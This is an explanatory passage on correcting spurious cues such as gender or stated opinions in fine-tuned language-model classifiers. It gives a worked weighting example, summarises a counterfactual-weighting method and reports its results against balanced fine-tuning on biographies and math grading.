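A classifier that has learned the training data perfectly outputs the last factor when given xₛ. The best weight for each version is therefore P(s ∣ c), the share of training biographies with content c that have gender s.

Suppose the content alone gives "attorney" a probability of 80 per cent, both occupations are equally common, and men make up 95 per cent of the attorneys and 5 per cent of the paralegals. The classifier then predicts 98.7 per cent for the version about a man and 17.4 per cent for the one about a woman. The unweighted average of the two is 58 per cent. Men account for 77 per cent of the training biographies with this content, so weights of 0.77 and 0.23 give the correct 80 per cent.

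In general, nobody can work out these weights from the trained classifier and unlabelled test data. The classifier would make the same two predictions if men made up 99 per cent of attorneys and about 22 per cent of paralegals, and the content alone gave "attorney" a probability of 94 per cent. The weights would then have to be about 0.95 and 0.05. Only the training data could show which case applies.

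Matton and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first weights each version by the probability the language model gives its text. This recovers the best weights if those probabilities match the training data and the edits are equally natural. The second weights all versions equally. The resulting probabilities can be wrong, but they rank the texts in the same order as the best predictor, as long as the cue is unrelated to the content among texts with the same label. An automatic procedure chooses between the two by checking the predictions and weights for signs that the first method's assumptions fail.

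They tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on the biographies and on grading solutions to math problems. In the grading task, the cue was a stated opinion about whether the solution was correct. They fine-tuned the models on data with a strong cue, then reversed the cue's link to the label in the test data. Some models learned to predict all the tokens, and others only the label. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

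| Method | Mathematics, all tokens | Mathematics, label only | Biographies, all tokens | Biographies, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Weights from text probabilities | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Automatic choice | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

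On biographies, the automatic choice matched or nearly matched fine-tuning on balanced data. In mathematics, it did better in one of the two settings but much worse in the other, at 0.676 against 0.791. Its probabilities were also less reliable when training covered only the label, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.15 on both tasks, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the balanced models.

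A simple version for the dialogue system would delete "I need to" from every request before passing it to BERT. This would guarantee the same prediction with and without the phrase, which contrastive pre-training cannot do. Yang and colleagues report no such baseline. Deletion might not be enough, because a model that relied on a cue during training may have learned too little about the rest of the text, which could explain the shortfall in mathematics. Developers would also still have to judge which phrases are safe to delete.
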